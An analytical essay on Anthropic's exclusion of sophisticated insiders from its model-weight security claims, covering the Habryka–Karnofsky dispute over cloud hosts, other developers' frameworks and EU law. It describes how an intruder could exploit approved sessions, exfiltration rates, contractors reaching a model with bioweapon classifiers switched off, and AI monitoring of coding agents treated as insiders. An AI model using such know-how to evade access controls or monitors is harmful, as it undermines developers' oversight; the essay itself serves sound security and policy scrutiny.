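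Anthropic had planned for intruders who get this far. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes its controls as covering an attack from first entry, through movement between systems, to the removal of the weights. The difference between the criminal and the engineer is clearest with two-party authorization. A criminal who has stolen an engineer's password still needs her security key and then a colleague's approval. The colleague may know that she is on holiday, or may call her and learn that she never made the request. An engineer who plans a theft can answer that call and give a convincing reason. Anthropic could therefore be well protected against hijacked accounts but poorly protected against their owners, so excluding these insiders does not by itself make the claim about criminals false.

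But approval protects the weights only if the criminal has to request it. An intruder who has installed software on the engineer's laptop can wait until she requests access, touches her key and gets approval, then use the open session. Automatic expiry limits how long the session lasts, but the intruder can wait for the next one. The weaknesses that help a dishonest engineer, such as permanent access and careless approvers, help the intruder too. Even a careful approver who messages the engineer to check a request may get a reply from the intruder, who controls her account.

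A limit on outgoing data can still work in these cases. Suppose the engineer has one four-hour session of access a month and the weights compress to 100 gigabytes. At 10 megabits per second, an intruder could take at most 18 gigabytes per session and would need six sessions, or about half a year, to take the whole file. At one gigabit per second, the intruder could take it all in the first session. Anthropic has not said which rate is closer to its own limit.

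A developer that excludes engineers with access from its claim still has to show that an intruder controlling one of their laptops would fail. A test could start by giving red-teamers control of such a laptop, barring them only from help that a willing engineer could give, such as a plausible explanation to a colleague. The size of the excluded group also matters to the claim about outsiders, because more engineers with access means more laptops for a criminal to choose from.

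AI is making such attacks easier. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, found that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. A small gang may now be able to attempt intrusions that once required a large one, and Anthropic's claim covered gangs of both sizes.

### What more capable models have changed

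The weapons argument is still somewhat persuasive for the threat it was written about. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft" for models that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. These precautions are close to what Karnofsky considered sufficient.

Jailbreaks and theft are harder to compare than they were, because Anthropic is trying to make jailbreaks rarer. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks of its biological weapons classifiers, and that the system had met its goal of matching or exceeding the combined findings of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. If Anthropic fixes what the system finds, theft will account for a larger share of the remaining risk. But *Anthropic's August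 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. People may not need to steal a model if its safeguards can fail for that long.

More capable models undermine the premise that the danger comes from large numbers of users, because a single team with one stolen copy would be enough to pose a danger. Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for models that could help a well-resourced team develop novel chemical or biological weapons by providing expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for these models. The commentary reports that Anthropic still rated this risk as low in August 2026, with substantial uncertainty.

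The sabotage argument has held up less well. Anthropic's present threshold for automated research covers models that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. At that level Anthropic considers theft of the weights a danger, and recommends that developers show that even malicious insiders with "maximal levels of access" could not do significantly more harm. The argument therefore fails somewhere below the new threshold, though it could still have been right for the least capable models it covered, because the threshold is far above AI R&D-4. Anthropic may have trouble recognizing where the argument fails. According to the commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to distinguish them, and Anthropic is now less confident in rating the risk as low.

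Neither argument covered hacking. In May 2025 Anthropic listed sophisticated cyberattacks among the capabilities it was still investigating and said they might warrant ASL-3 security, but it set no threshold. According to the commentary, it still had none by August 2026. Yet cyber capabilities had driven more of the changes in Anthropic's report than any other subject, including changes to its appendix on weight security. A single criminal group with a stolen model could attack thousands of organizations, so it would not be very reassuring that only a few people had the copy. The risk of such attacks is a stronger reason to worry about one dishonest engineer than either of the threats Anthropic discussed in its changelog.

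On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model from November to January, partly to improve the protection of its weights. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Mathur writes that no security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make theft by hackers harder. Those clusters could also reduce the number of employees who can reach the weights, but they would not keep out an engineer authorized to work on them.

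## Who counts as an insider?

In May 2025, Anthropic left some people out of its promise, and how many depends on what "insider" and "systems that process model weights" mean in the new footnote. Anthropic defined neither phrase, although the policy's glossary defines even ordinary terms such as "evaluations". The excluded group could be a few administrators at Anthropic or thousands of people, many of them employed by other companies.

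### Which systems process weights

The policy needs to limit what counts as access to a system that processes model weights, but it doesn't. In a loose sense, everyone who types a question into Claude has such access, because a server must process the model's weights to answer. Anthropic can't have meant that, since every employee who uses Claude would then be a sophisticated insider, and the promise about basic insiders would cover almost nobody.

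A strict limit would count only the systems that let someone read or copy the weights, such as the storage servers and the software that controls permissions. A company could leave those systems to a few administrators. Most researchers would then be basic insiders, and the promise would cover them.

Greenblatt instead guessed that an employee has access if she can operate on the weights in any way other than through a trusted API, an interface so restricted that the company is very confident in its security. On this reading, a researcher who fine-tunes a model with her own code has access even if she never opens the weights file, and so does an engineer who can change the program that serves Claude to customers. Guessing from outside the company, Greenblatt thought such employees could be a high fraction of the technical staff.

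His reading makes sense, since code that runs on the weights could leak them, but the size of the excluded group then depends on the company's tools. Suppose 400 researchers run their own code on the weights. If the company moves 350 of them to a trusted interface and stops accepting their requests for anything more, the excluded group falls to 50. Under the strict limit, the group's size would not change, because it never included those researchers.

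### The companies that host Claude

A separate dispute over the word "insider" began in November 2025. Claude already ran in data centers belonging to Amazon and Google, and Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host it too. That day, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The policy's list of attackers in scope includes "corporate espionage teams", and a senior executive at one of the three hosts could order such a team to take Claude's weights from machines in the company's own buildings. Habryka argued that Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against this and probably wasn't. He objected that the arrangement didn't match what Anthropic had written, though he didn't consider it especially reckless.

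Habryka also checked whether any of the policy's exclusions covered the case. Anthropic had excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop novel attacks using unknown software flaws. A company that owns the building doesn't need such an attack, and Habryka thought that a list long enough to include Amazon and Google would be hard to limit to ten. He rejected the remaining exclusion, for sophisticated insiders, because everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

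Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company had extended its ASL-3 protections to cloud environments without exceptions. His reply didn't settle whom the protections were meant to stop. According to Habryka, Clinton then told him that the May revision had addressed Habryka's concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky said the same publicly.

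Karnofsky said he had searched the web for "insider risk" and opened the first authoritative-looking result, *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's definition seemed to support his reading. He considered people with authorized access a natural category, regardless of who employs them.

Habryka answered that he had discussed the question with between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and that nobody outside Anthropic had found Karnofsky's reading natural. Claude and Gemini also agreed with him. He chose this small sample himself, and chatbots reading the same policy add little to it. His argument from consequences was better. If access makes someone an insider regardless of employer, Anthropic could send its weights unencrypted to the chief executive of a rival company with a request not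 to use them, and it would still have kept its promise if the rival used them anyway. Karnofsky later pointed out that Anthropic could treat a theft as a security incident even if the thief was out of scope, but this doesn't answer an objection about what the company had promised.

They also disagreed about how likely such a theft was. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three hosts would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, while Karnofsky doubted that the hosts even had teams for stealing from partners. Anthropic listed groups of attackers without regard to their motivation, so the likelihood of an attempt doesn't settle the scope of its claim.

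### Evidence from the policy's own wording

Most of the policy's text supports Habryka. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", so both the basic and the sophisticated insiders it describes should be internal employees too. In the changelog, Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying that only a small number of "employees" might be capable of theft, which would be a strange reason to exclude the staff of three of the world's largest companies. Anthropic's older ASL-2 standard, an appendix to the same policy, also put vendors under "supply chain" and the insider risk program under "workforce".

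Another clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. This suggests that Anthropic regarded hosts as outsiders with safeguards of their own, but the clause would be useful even if the host's staff were insiders, because criminals can attack a host's data center too.

Anthropic's footnote, however, uses "insider" instead of repeating "employee", and security specialists often use "insider" to cover more than employees. CISA defines an insider as anyone who has or had "authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources". Its examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair persons who hold a badge. It also describes "third-party threats", which typically come from contractors or vendors who are not formal members of the organization but have some access to its facilities or systems. Karnofsky was therefore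 right that the term can include people who are not employees.

CISA's definition is less helpful for deciding who is an insider at Anthropic. It includes former employees and even people who merely know about an organization's prices or plans. It also doesn't settle whether a cloud company's technician is an insider at the AI developer whose weights the company stores. A technician with an Amazon badge that admits him to Amazon's building, for example, is clearly Amazon's insider. He is also Anthropic's only if working on a server counts as authorized access to the weights stored there, and Anthropic may never have heard of him. CISA updated its guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine's account of the changes doesn't mention a new definition.

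RAND's 2024 report, which Anthropic's policy listed as guidance, gives "company employees" as an example of insider threats. Someone who searched the report during the exchange noticed that calling employees an example implies there are other kinds, but that nearly every passage on insider threats mentions only employees. A reader who used the report to interpret Anthropic's footnote would probably conclude that "insiders" means only employees.

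### Permission to read the weights and access to the machines

Much of the disagreement was about the word "access". A technician may have his employer's permission to enter a data center and replace a part in a machine, and an engineer there may be able to log in to the same machine, without either having permission to read Claude's weights. The footnote refers to access to "systems", which both of them have. Habryka read it literally. Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights, and said he had asked around and still wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded the footnote that way.

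Karnofsky now said that the attackers in scope included partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. That probably describes most of the people a host would use for the theft Habryka had imagined, which Karnofsky had at first called out of scope. They still disagreed, mainly about whether Anthropic was in fact highly protected against these employees. Karnofsky had the impression that it was, though he didn't know all the details, and Habryka thought it unlikely.

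Four invented people show how much depends on each phrase:

- A researcher at Anthropic can request access to the weights.
- A contractor works for Anthropic through an agency. Her company account lets her log in to servers that run Claude, but she has no permission to read the weights.
- A technician at a cloud company replaces parts in those servers.
- An executive at the cloud company can send staff to any machine it owns. Anthropic has not authorized him or the technician to read the weights.

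The table shows whether Anthropic's promise covers a theft by each of them.

| Person | "Access" means permission to read the weights | "Access" means access to the machines; insiders are Anthropic's own staff | "Access" means access to the machines; insiders include hosts' staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Contractor | In scope | Depends on whether contractors count as staff | Out of scope |
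| Cloud technician | In scope | In scope | Out of scope |
| Cloud executive | In scope | In scope | Out of scope |

The definition of "insider" matters for these four only if access includes access to the machines, not just permission to read the weights. In that case, the definition determines whether the promise covers the hosts.

Even for readers who reject Karnofsky's definition, it is uncertain whether the contractor counts as an insider. Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees "or at most contractors". If contractors count, the promise doesn't cover theft by her, just as it doesn't cover theft by an employee with the same account. If they don't count, the promise does cover it. Anthropic would then be promising more about agency workers than about its own employees, which would be odd because both have the same access.

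An executive who orders a theft is directing a corporate espionage team, which is one of the groups on Anthropic's list. A technician acting alone fits none of the listed groups unless he counts as an insider. He is in scope only because Anthropic promises protection against "most attackers" in the standard and refers to non-state attackers in general in the policy's summary.

The executive's row would change if Anthropic had authorized him to access the weights. Habryka suspected that Anthropic might consider the heads of the cloud companies authorized because it couldn't otherwise use their data centers. Karnofsky said parts of Habryka's summary were wrong, but he didn't say who at the partner companies was authorized to access the weights.

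### Estimates of the excluded group

Habryka understood Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider to include about 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100 when they read the policy. If each person had the illustrative 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of attempting a theft used earlier, the chance of at least one attempt in a year would be 5 to 10 percent for the smaller group and 86 to 95 percent for the larger. The second range may be much too high, because someone who replaces disks is probably less likely to try than an engineer who knows how to run the model.

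Karnofsky didn't think that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights. He expected fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it to meet the definition. If he was right, the total is less than twice the number at Anthropic. For example, if 100 people at Anthropic met the definition, the total would be under 200.

On Greenblatt's reading, the number of excluded insiders at Anthropic could be large. If a company had 1,000 technical employees and half of them could run their own code on the weights, its claim would exclude 500 people, without counting anyone at a host. So even if Habryka is right about what "insider" means, the exclusion might not be small.

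After Karnofsky explained what he meant by access, Habryka said hundreds of people worldwide had both the opportunity and a motive to access the weights. He added that the number might be only tens, because he didn't know whom Anthropic had authorized at the other companies. None of these figures comes from a count.

### Has Anthropic clarified the term?

Habryka was about 75 percent confident that a neutral third party would prefer his interpretation. Karnofsky remained unconvinced that his own reading was the unusual one, but said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the point. Habryka suggested three ways to do this, in order of preference: an explicit exception for the major hosts, a different word for the excluded group, or a clear definition of "insider".

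Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 and published a risk report with the new one. In the report, Anthropic again excluded sophisticated insiders and defined them by their access to "systems that process model weights", without explaining which systems it meant or who counts as an insider. It still named corporate espionage actors among the attackers it protected against, so Habryka's objection applies to the newer text too. One of the report's two versions of the exclusion includes insiders who can request temporary access, as the 2025 footnote did, while the other mentions only those with persistent access.

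Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", so it no longer treats "employee" and "insider" as equivalent. It lists contractors alongside employees as people whose conduct a developer may have to restrict, and another passage counts both humans and AI systems as insiders. These passages make it easier to argue that a contractor is an insider. But they concern plans and recommendations for much more capable models than those the 2025 footnote covered, and they don't mention the staff of the companies that host Claude.

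## What do frontier developers now promise about insiders?

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since, most recently in July. The rewrite's claim to protect model weights did not cover threats from engineers who can access them. Anthropic now recommends that all developers defend against these insiders once AI can take over AI research, but it has committed to doing so only under certain conditions. Other companies' frameworks divide up insider threats differently, and some describe controls on staff without promising that they will work.

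### Commitments, goals and recommendations

Anthropic's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the earlier version of the policy as a set of if-then commitments, which called for stricter safeguards once a model reached certain capabilities. Anthropic dropped this structure because, it argued, the danger from AI depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Version 3.0 therefore has two lists for each capability threshold, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes that it can't commit to following the second list unilaterally.

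Alongside the policy, Anthropic publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with dated goals, which it describes as public goals and not "hard commitments". Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report, which describes the company's safeguards and assesses the remaining danger. The table shows the status of the main statements about insiders.

| What Anthropic has written | Status |
|---|---|
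| It will keep protections at least as robust as its ASL-3 protections, which do not cover insiders with access to the weights | Commitment |
| It will keep to the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report, or report noteworthy changes | Commitment |
| It will keep central records of all critical AI development and search them for concerning behaviour by insiders | Goal, due 1 January 2027 |
| Developers should show that even insiders with the most access could not do significantly more harm | Recommendation to the industry |

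Some critics doubt that even the first two rows are commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic could also change the old policy, and did so in May 2025, but that policy was specific enough for outsiders to see what the company had removed. A promise to stay "equally or more robust" is less specific, so changes are harder for outsiders to identify.

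### Insiders with access are still out of scope

Anthropic still distinguishes between basic and sophisticated insiders, under slightly different names. In the Risk Report that accompanied its new policy, it wrote that its ASL-3 protections cover "unsophisticated insiders" but not sophisticated ones, whom it still defines by their access. It also still excludes government programs that specifically target the company, so insiders working for a government are generally out of scope too.

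Anthropic also weakened its claim. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the company had to be highly protected against the attackers in scope before it could say it met the standard. In the February report, its safeguards "aim to be" that strong. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, but says it can't make guarantees because attackers continually adapt. If an accountant without access to the weights stole them, Anthropic would have missed an aim, but it would have broken a commitment only if its protections had weakened since it made the promise.

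Anthropic has changed its reason for not promising protection against insiders with access. In May 2025 it argued that the threats in question did not warrant protection against such insiders. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would require security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

Both reasons can be true, since a company may lack a defence that it also considers unnecessary. The first is about what a thief could do with the model, while in the second Anthropic admits a limit of its own controls. Anthropic hasn't withdrawn the first reason and still reprints it in the policy's changelog. It gave the second for state attackers and insiders together, and may have been thinking mainly of state attackers.

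Taken at face value, the newer reason lends some support to Greenblatt's suspicion about May 2025. If Anthropic could not defend against engineers with access in February 2026, it probably could not do so nine months earlier, when its controls were newer and its limits on outgoing data were preliminary. But the old footnote promised only to mitigate "most insider risk", so this does not show that Anthropic broke its commitment.

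Anthropic's way of releasing models also now depends more on protecting the weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, its widely available Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only invited customers can use. The difference is that Fable 5 runs with a broader set of classifiers. Because the weights are the same, anyone who stole Fable 5's would also have the restricted model, and an engineer who helps to serve Fable 5 may not need access to a system labelled Mythos to steal them.

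### The controls Anthropic has promised to keep

For models that could help people with basic training make weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. The policy names some of these, such as classifiers and rewards for finding jailbreaks, but refers to the rest only as "a number of noteworthy security controls". Two-party authorization appears in the company's 2025 account of ASL-3 and in the February Risk Report, but not in the policy's list. The Risk Report includes it among ten notable controls, covering both the weights and other sensitive resources.

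Under the new policy, once Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. It must also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. If the company replaced two-party authorization with something it considered better, it could comply by explaining the change in its next Risk Report, so outsiders might not learn of the change for up to six months.

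Most of the ten controls guard against an outsider who has stolen an employee's password or session. They include physical security keys, approved devices and network locations, and a rule that people with privileged cloud accounts must verify their identity every hour. An engineer planning a theft passes these checks during her normal work.

Four of the controls would hinder her more directly: the second employee's approval, the limits on outgoing data, the restrictions on where anyone can store weights, and central monitoring. A rule that only approved software can run on employees' devices would also limit the tools she could use. Anthropic introduced the approval requirement to stop a "single point of compromise" from leading to unauthorized access, and withheld part of its description for public safety. It does not claim that the requirement would stop someone with authorized access,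 which is consistent with leaving her out of scope.

In October 2024, Anthropic planned broader measures aimed at staff. It intended to introduce several clearance levels, divide sensitive information among them, teach employees about insider risk and run a structured program to encourage them to report it. The February 2026 list does not mention the program, but Anthropic presented the list as a selection, so the omission is only weak evidence that the program does not exist.

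The current policy refers to "regular-clearance" employees, so the clearance levels do exist. Until July 2026, all regular-clearance employees could read the complete Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must share the complete reports with at least 200 employees, and it gives other regular-clearance employees a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information is important to its assessment but so sensitive that a growing company should restrict it. This applies access minimization to documents and should make it harder for a dishonest employee to study the company's defences. But Anthropic also relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out something important, and fewer people can now do that for the most sensitive passages.

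### Protection against insiders with the most access

Anthropic's strongest language about insiders is in its recommendations for models that automate AI research. It asks developers to restrict employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO", along with the most privileged technical staff. A developer would need an internal usage policy and some combination of divided access, controls and monitoring to prevent these people from getting around it.

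In this recommendation, Anthropic asks developers to account for more than theft. A malicious insider could also secretly modify the model, or use it inside the company, where tools are often less restricted than the products sold to customers. An employee who uses an unguarded model to plan an attack has no reason to copy its weights, so a company could keep all its promises about preventing theft and still fail to stop her.

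Anthropic had a small insider incident in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to write and grade text for training AI, exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests about biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes.

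The contractors took no weights and did not breach the company's core networks, so the incident doesn't count against the weight-protection claim. But it does count against a premise behind the May 2025 exclusion of insiders, that unguarded access is more likely to come from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Jailbreaks and theft both involve getting past a safeguard that is switched on, but the contractors reached a model whose safeguard was off. They were also several steps removed from the engineers the exclusion covered, which suggests that a developer should count people who can use an unguarded model separately from those who can reach its weights.

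The passage about the chief executive appears only in the new policy's list of recommendations for the industry. In the adjacent list of its own plans, Anthropic promises to record and analyze its AI development, test its safeguards, and explore unusual security projects, but it does not promise to stop an insider with full access. Readers can easily mistake the recommendation for a promise. Thezvi's generally critical review approved of the policy on this point and took it to mean that Anthropic's security must now protect against insiders.

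There are two situations in which Anthropic would have to go further, both set out in an appendix on competitors:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations. It would delay development if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
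- **All its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every company with such a model can make strong arguments of this kind, it must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay development until it does.

Neither situation looks likely soon. Amodei has said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, which makes a clear lead hard to establish, and a single careless competitor would rule out the second situation. Thezvi pointed out that the appendix omits what he considered the most likely case, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong rival with weaker safeguards. Anthropic could still choose to pause in that case, as it has since made explicit, but the policy would not require it to meet its own recommendation on insiders.

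A third commitment could matter sooner. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. For example, if another developer moved all its research behind interfaces that never expose the weights, and showed that this worked, Anthropic would have to try to do the same, though it would not have to delay a model in the meantime.

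### When the recommendation applies

Anthropic has kept the same wording on insiders from version 3.0 to version 3.4, but it has changed the threshold at which the recommendation applies. The latest change makes the threshold harder to reach in one respect.

Under version 3.1, Anthropic compared the pace of AI progress with the pace it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, but AI systems doing research bring it back to normal. AI has doubled the rate of progress, which could have met the threshold. Under version 3.4, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly. In this example, progress is no faster than usual, so the model doesn't cross the threshold on this test.

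Anthropic explained that it wants to identify the point at which AI improves itself at a rapidly increasing rate. That aim makes sense for the danger of runaway progress, but it has little to do with theft. The model in the example is equally useful to a rival that steals it whether or not other causes are slowing the field down, and would double the rival's pace of research under the same conditions. A threshold meant to protect against insiders would depend on what the thief could do with the model.

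The threshold's other test, whether models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers for at most about five times the cost, doesn't depend on the overall pace of progress. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier thresholds with less demanding versions of the same safeguards may make sense, but it has not yet added one for insiders. So even its recommendations currently leave a gap between precautions against opportunistic theft and protection against people with full access.

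Anthropic considers it plausible that its models will cross the threshold as early as the beginning of 2027. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a lower threshold, AI R&D-4, which the old policy set for automating an entry-level researcher's work. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming hard and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. Without knowing when its models cross a threshold, a company can't be sure when stricter protection against its staff is due.

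### Anthropic's goals for the next year

Anthropic (2026) lists its current goals in the October edition of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The goal that most directly concerns insiders is called "eyes on everything". By 1 January 2027, the company wants to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders.

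Such a search might have caught Ding's uploads, which Google logged but nobody noticed. AI could read far more of the records than a security team can, but false alarms would still be a problem. Google's software recorded six million events a day. At that volume, one false alarm per 100,000 events would produce 60 false alerts a day. If a real theft caused one alert a month, staff would have to find it among about 1,800 false ones.

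According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's offline monitoring, which reviews activity after it has happened, did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. Earlier that year, in its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its monitoring and security processes. It didn't think the errors posed significant risks with that model, but said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

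Anthropic includes AI systems among the insiders it intends to watch. The February Risk Report describes a system in which one AI model reviews some of the work of Anthropic's coding agents, other models sort the many alerts, and a researcher examines a selection. Recommended measures for agents resemble those for people: divided access, code review and monitoring. Read literally, the definition of a sophisticated insider would include an agent with persistent access to systems that process the weights, so the ASL-3 claim about theft would not cover it. Anthropic assesses the danger from such agents separately, as a risk of sabotage.

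Anthropic's second goal, "leveling up across the board", is to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centers to the list, because it is building its own. Having its own data centers could reduce its dependence on companies such as Amazon and Google, whose staff were the subject of Habryka's complaint. But people will still have to build, guard and repair the new sites, and more of them will work for Anthropic or its contractors. Under any definition, that will make insiders of some people Habryka would otherwise have counted as outsiders.

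If Anthropic's models do automate research in early 2027, they will do so before this deadline. The company expects to have accomplished most of its goals by then. The ones it names include "eyes on everything" but not the general improvement in security.

Anthropic also considered more radical ideas. Its *Previous goals* (2026) preserves a February list of projects the company might start. One was to pilot continuous vetting for people in high-risk roles, with defined screening criteria. Another was to pilot a system in which everyone, including researchers training models, worked through interfaces and never touched the raw weights. A third was to build models of normal behaviour to flag unusual user activity. Each would have dealt with insiders who have legitimate access.

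By April, Anthropic had chosen two other projects. One was a small prototype of how its work would look under extreme security, with isolated networks. The other was a way to check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal tampering but would not prevent copying. The list covered only experimental projects, so the company may have pursued vetting and interfaces elsewhere. Still, the interface pilot shows that some of Anthropic's researchers were working directly with raw weights in February 2026, although the company had planned in 2024 to give researchers tools that made this unnecessary.

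In May, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments, run work in them to measure the loss of productivity, and decided to deploy systems for running models in such environments in the near future. It had not focused on the physical security they would need. This omission is important because an insider stealing weights from an isolated network would have to carry them out of the building.

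Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't achieve it. When it moved the first phase of the isolation project from May to September, it explained that it wanted the same people to work on general security improvements. This openness makes the goals more useful than private plans would be. A goal is still weaker than a premise in a safety case, which has to describe a control that already works.

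### How other developers have framed the problem

Anthropic's approach is one of several among frontier developers. The frameworks compared here date from 2024 and 2025. Companies sometimes revise them, so each entry describes the version with the date given, which may not reflect the company's latest position.

Google DeepMind addressed individual access early, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024. One of the framework's security levels would lock down "unilateral access" to the raw weights, so that nobody outside the core research team could reach them alone, with exceptions for business needs. The wording resembles two-party authorization, but it left the core research team, the people most able to steal the weights, free to act alone.

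In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced its own security levels with recommendations based on RAND's, and it kept that approach in its September 2025 revision. It recommended security in line with SL2 for models that give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, and SL3 or SL4 for models that accelerate or automate AI research. RAND's levels cover insiders only from SL3, so the recommendation for weapons did not include protection against staff. Anthropic made a similar division in a different way, but the two companies differed on AI research, where Google DeepMind recommended levels that cover insiders and Anthropic argued in May 2025 that theft by insiders hardly mattered to the danger.

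Microsoft made the most direct promise. It said in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 that security for high-risk models would protect against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, and would include limiting access to the weights. It didn't distinguish between insiders with different levels of access. The wording is also ambiguous, because "most" could apply only to cybercrime groups or to insider threats as well.

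OpenAI wrote in a June 2024 post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, that access to the storage holding its research models' weights required approval from more than one person. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 would let only a core research team access high-risk models, and only a small number of experts access the most dangerous ones. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 aimed to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* of February 2025 directed its security measures at preventing unauthorized access to the weights.

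| Developer and date of text | What it covers | Result or control | Approval by a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February and July 2026 | Insiders without access to systems that process the weights | Result, as an aim, and a list of controls | Yes, listed among current controls |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | People outside the core research team | Control | Implied by the ban on unilateral access |
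| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Depends on the RAND level for each capability | Recommended level of security | Not stated separately; part of RAND's measures from SL3 |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Insider threats, without a division by access | Result, with examples of controls | Not compared here |
| OpenAI, June 2024 | Anyone who requests access to stored research weights | Control | Yes |
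| Meta, February 2025 | Everyone outside a core team or small group of experts | Control | Not compared here |
| xAI, August 2025 | Motivated non-state actors | Result | Not compared here |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Unauthorized access to the weights | Result, as the purpose of its controls | Not compared here |

The texts differ most in how they treat an engineer who has access to the weights and steals them for money. Anthropic explicitly excludes her from its promise. Under Microsoft's wording she is an insider threat, so her theft would count against its promise. xAI's wording also seems to include her, because an engineer acting for herself is a non-state actor, though xAI may have been thinking only of outsiders. Whether Amazon's promise covers her depends on whether copying the weights without permission counts as gaining unauthorized access or only as misusing access she already had.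 Anthropic promises the least on this point, but its text is the only one of the four that is clear about whether such an engineer is covered.

The second difference is that some developers promise specific controls, while others promise a result. OpenAI could keep its promise about approvals even if two careless colleagues approved a thief's request, and Meta could keep its promise even if the thief belonged to its core research team. Microsoft and xAI promised more, because they described whom their security would stop. But a company that promises a broad result in one sentence may have done less to achieve it than one that publishes ten controls and admits they are not enough. Anthropic's exclusion has drawn criticism partly because its documents are detailed enough for critics to find it.

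## What do laws and official codes require?

The European Union and three American states now regulate how frontier developers protect their model weights. EU law requires an adequate level of security, and the official code on how to comply includes insiders among the threats. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish and follow a policy that covers theft by insiders, but none of the three states sets a minimum level of protection.

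### The European Union's security duty

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models, whose effects could spread across the EU's market or society. Article 55 requires these providers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay.

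These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Article 55 requires adequate security itself, so a provider with an impressive policy but weak controls would violate it. But the article doesn't define "adequate" or specify which attackers providers must protect against. Recital 114, part of the preamble that explains the law's purpose, repeats the phrase without defining it. Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, providers may use an approved code of practice to show that they comply.

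### Insiders in the EU's code of practice

Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk.

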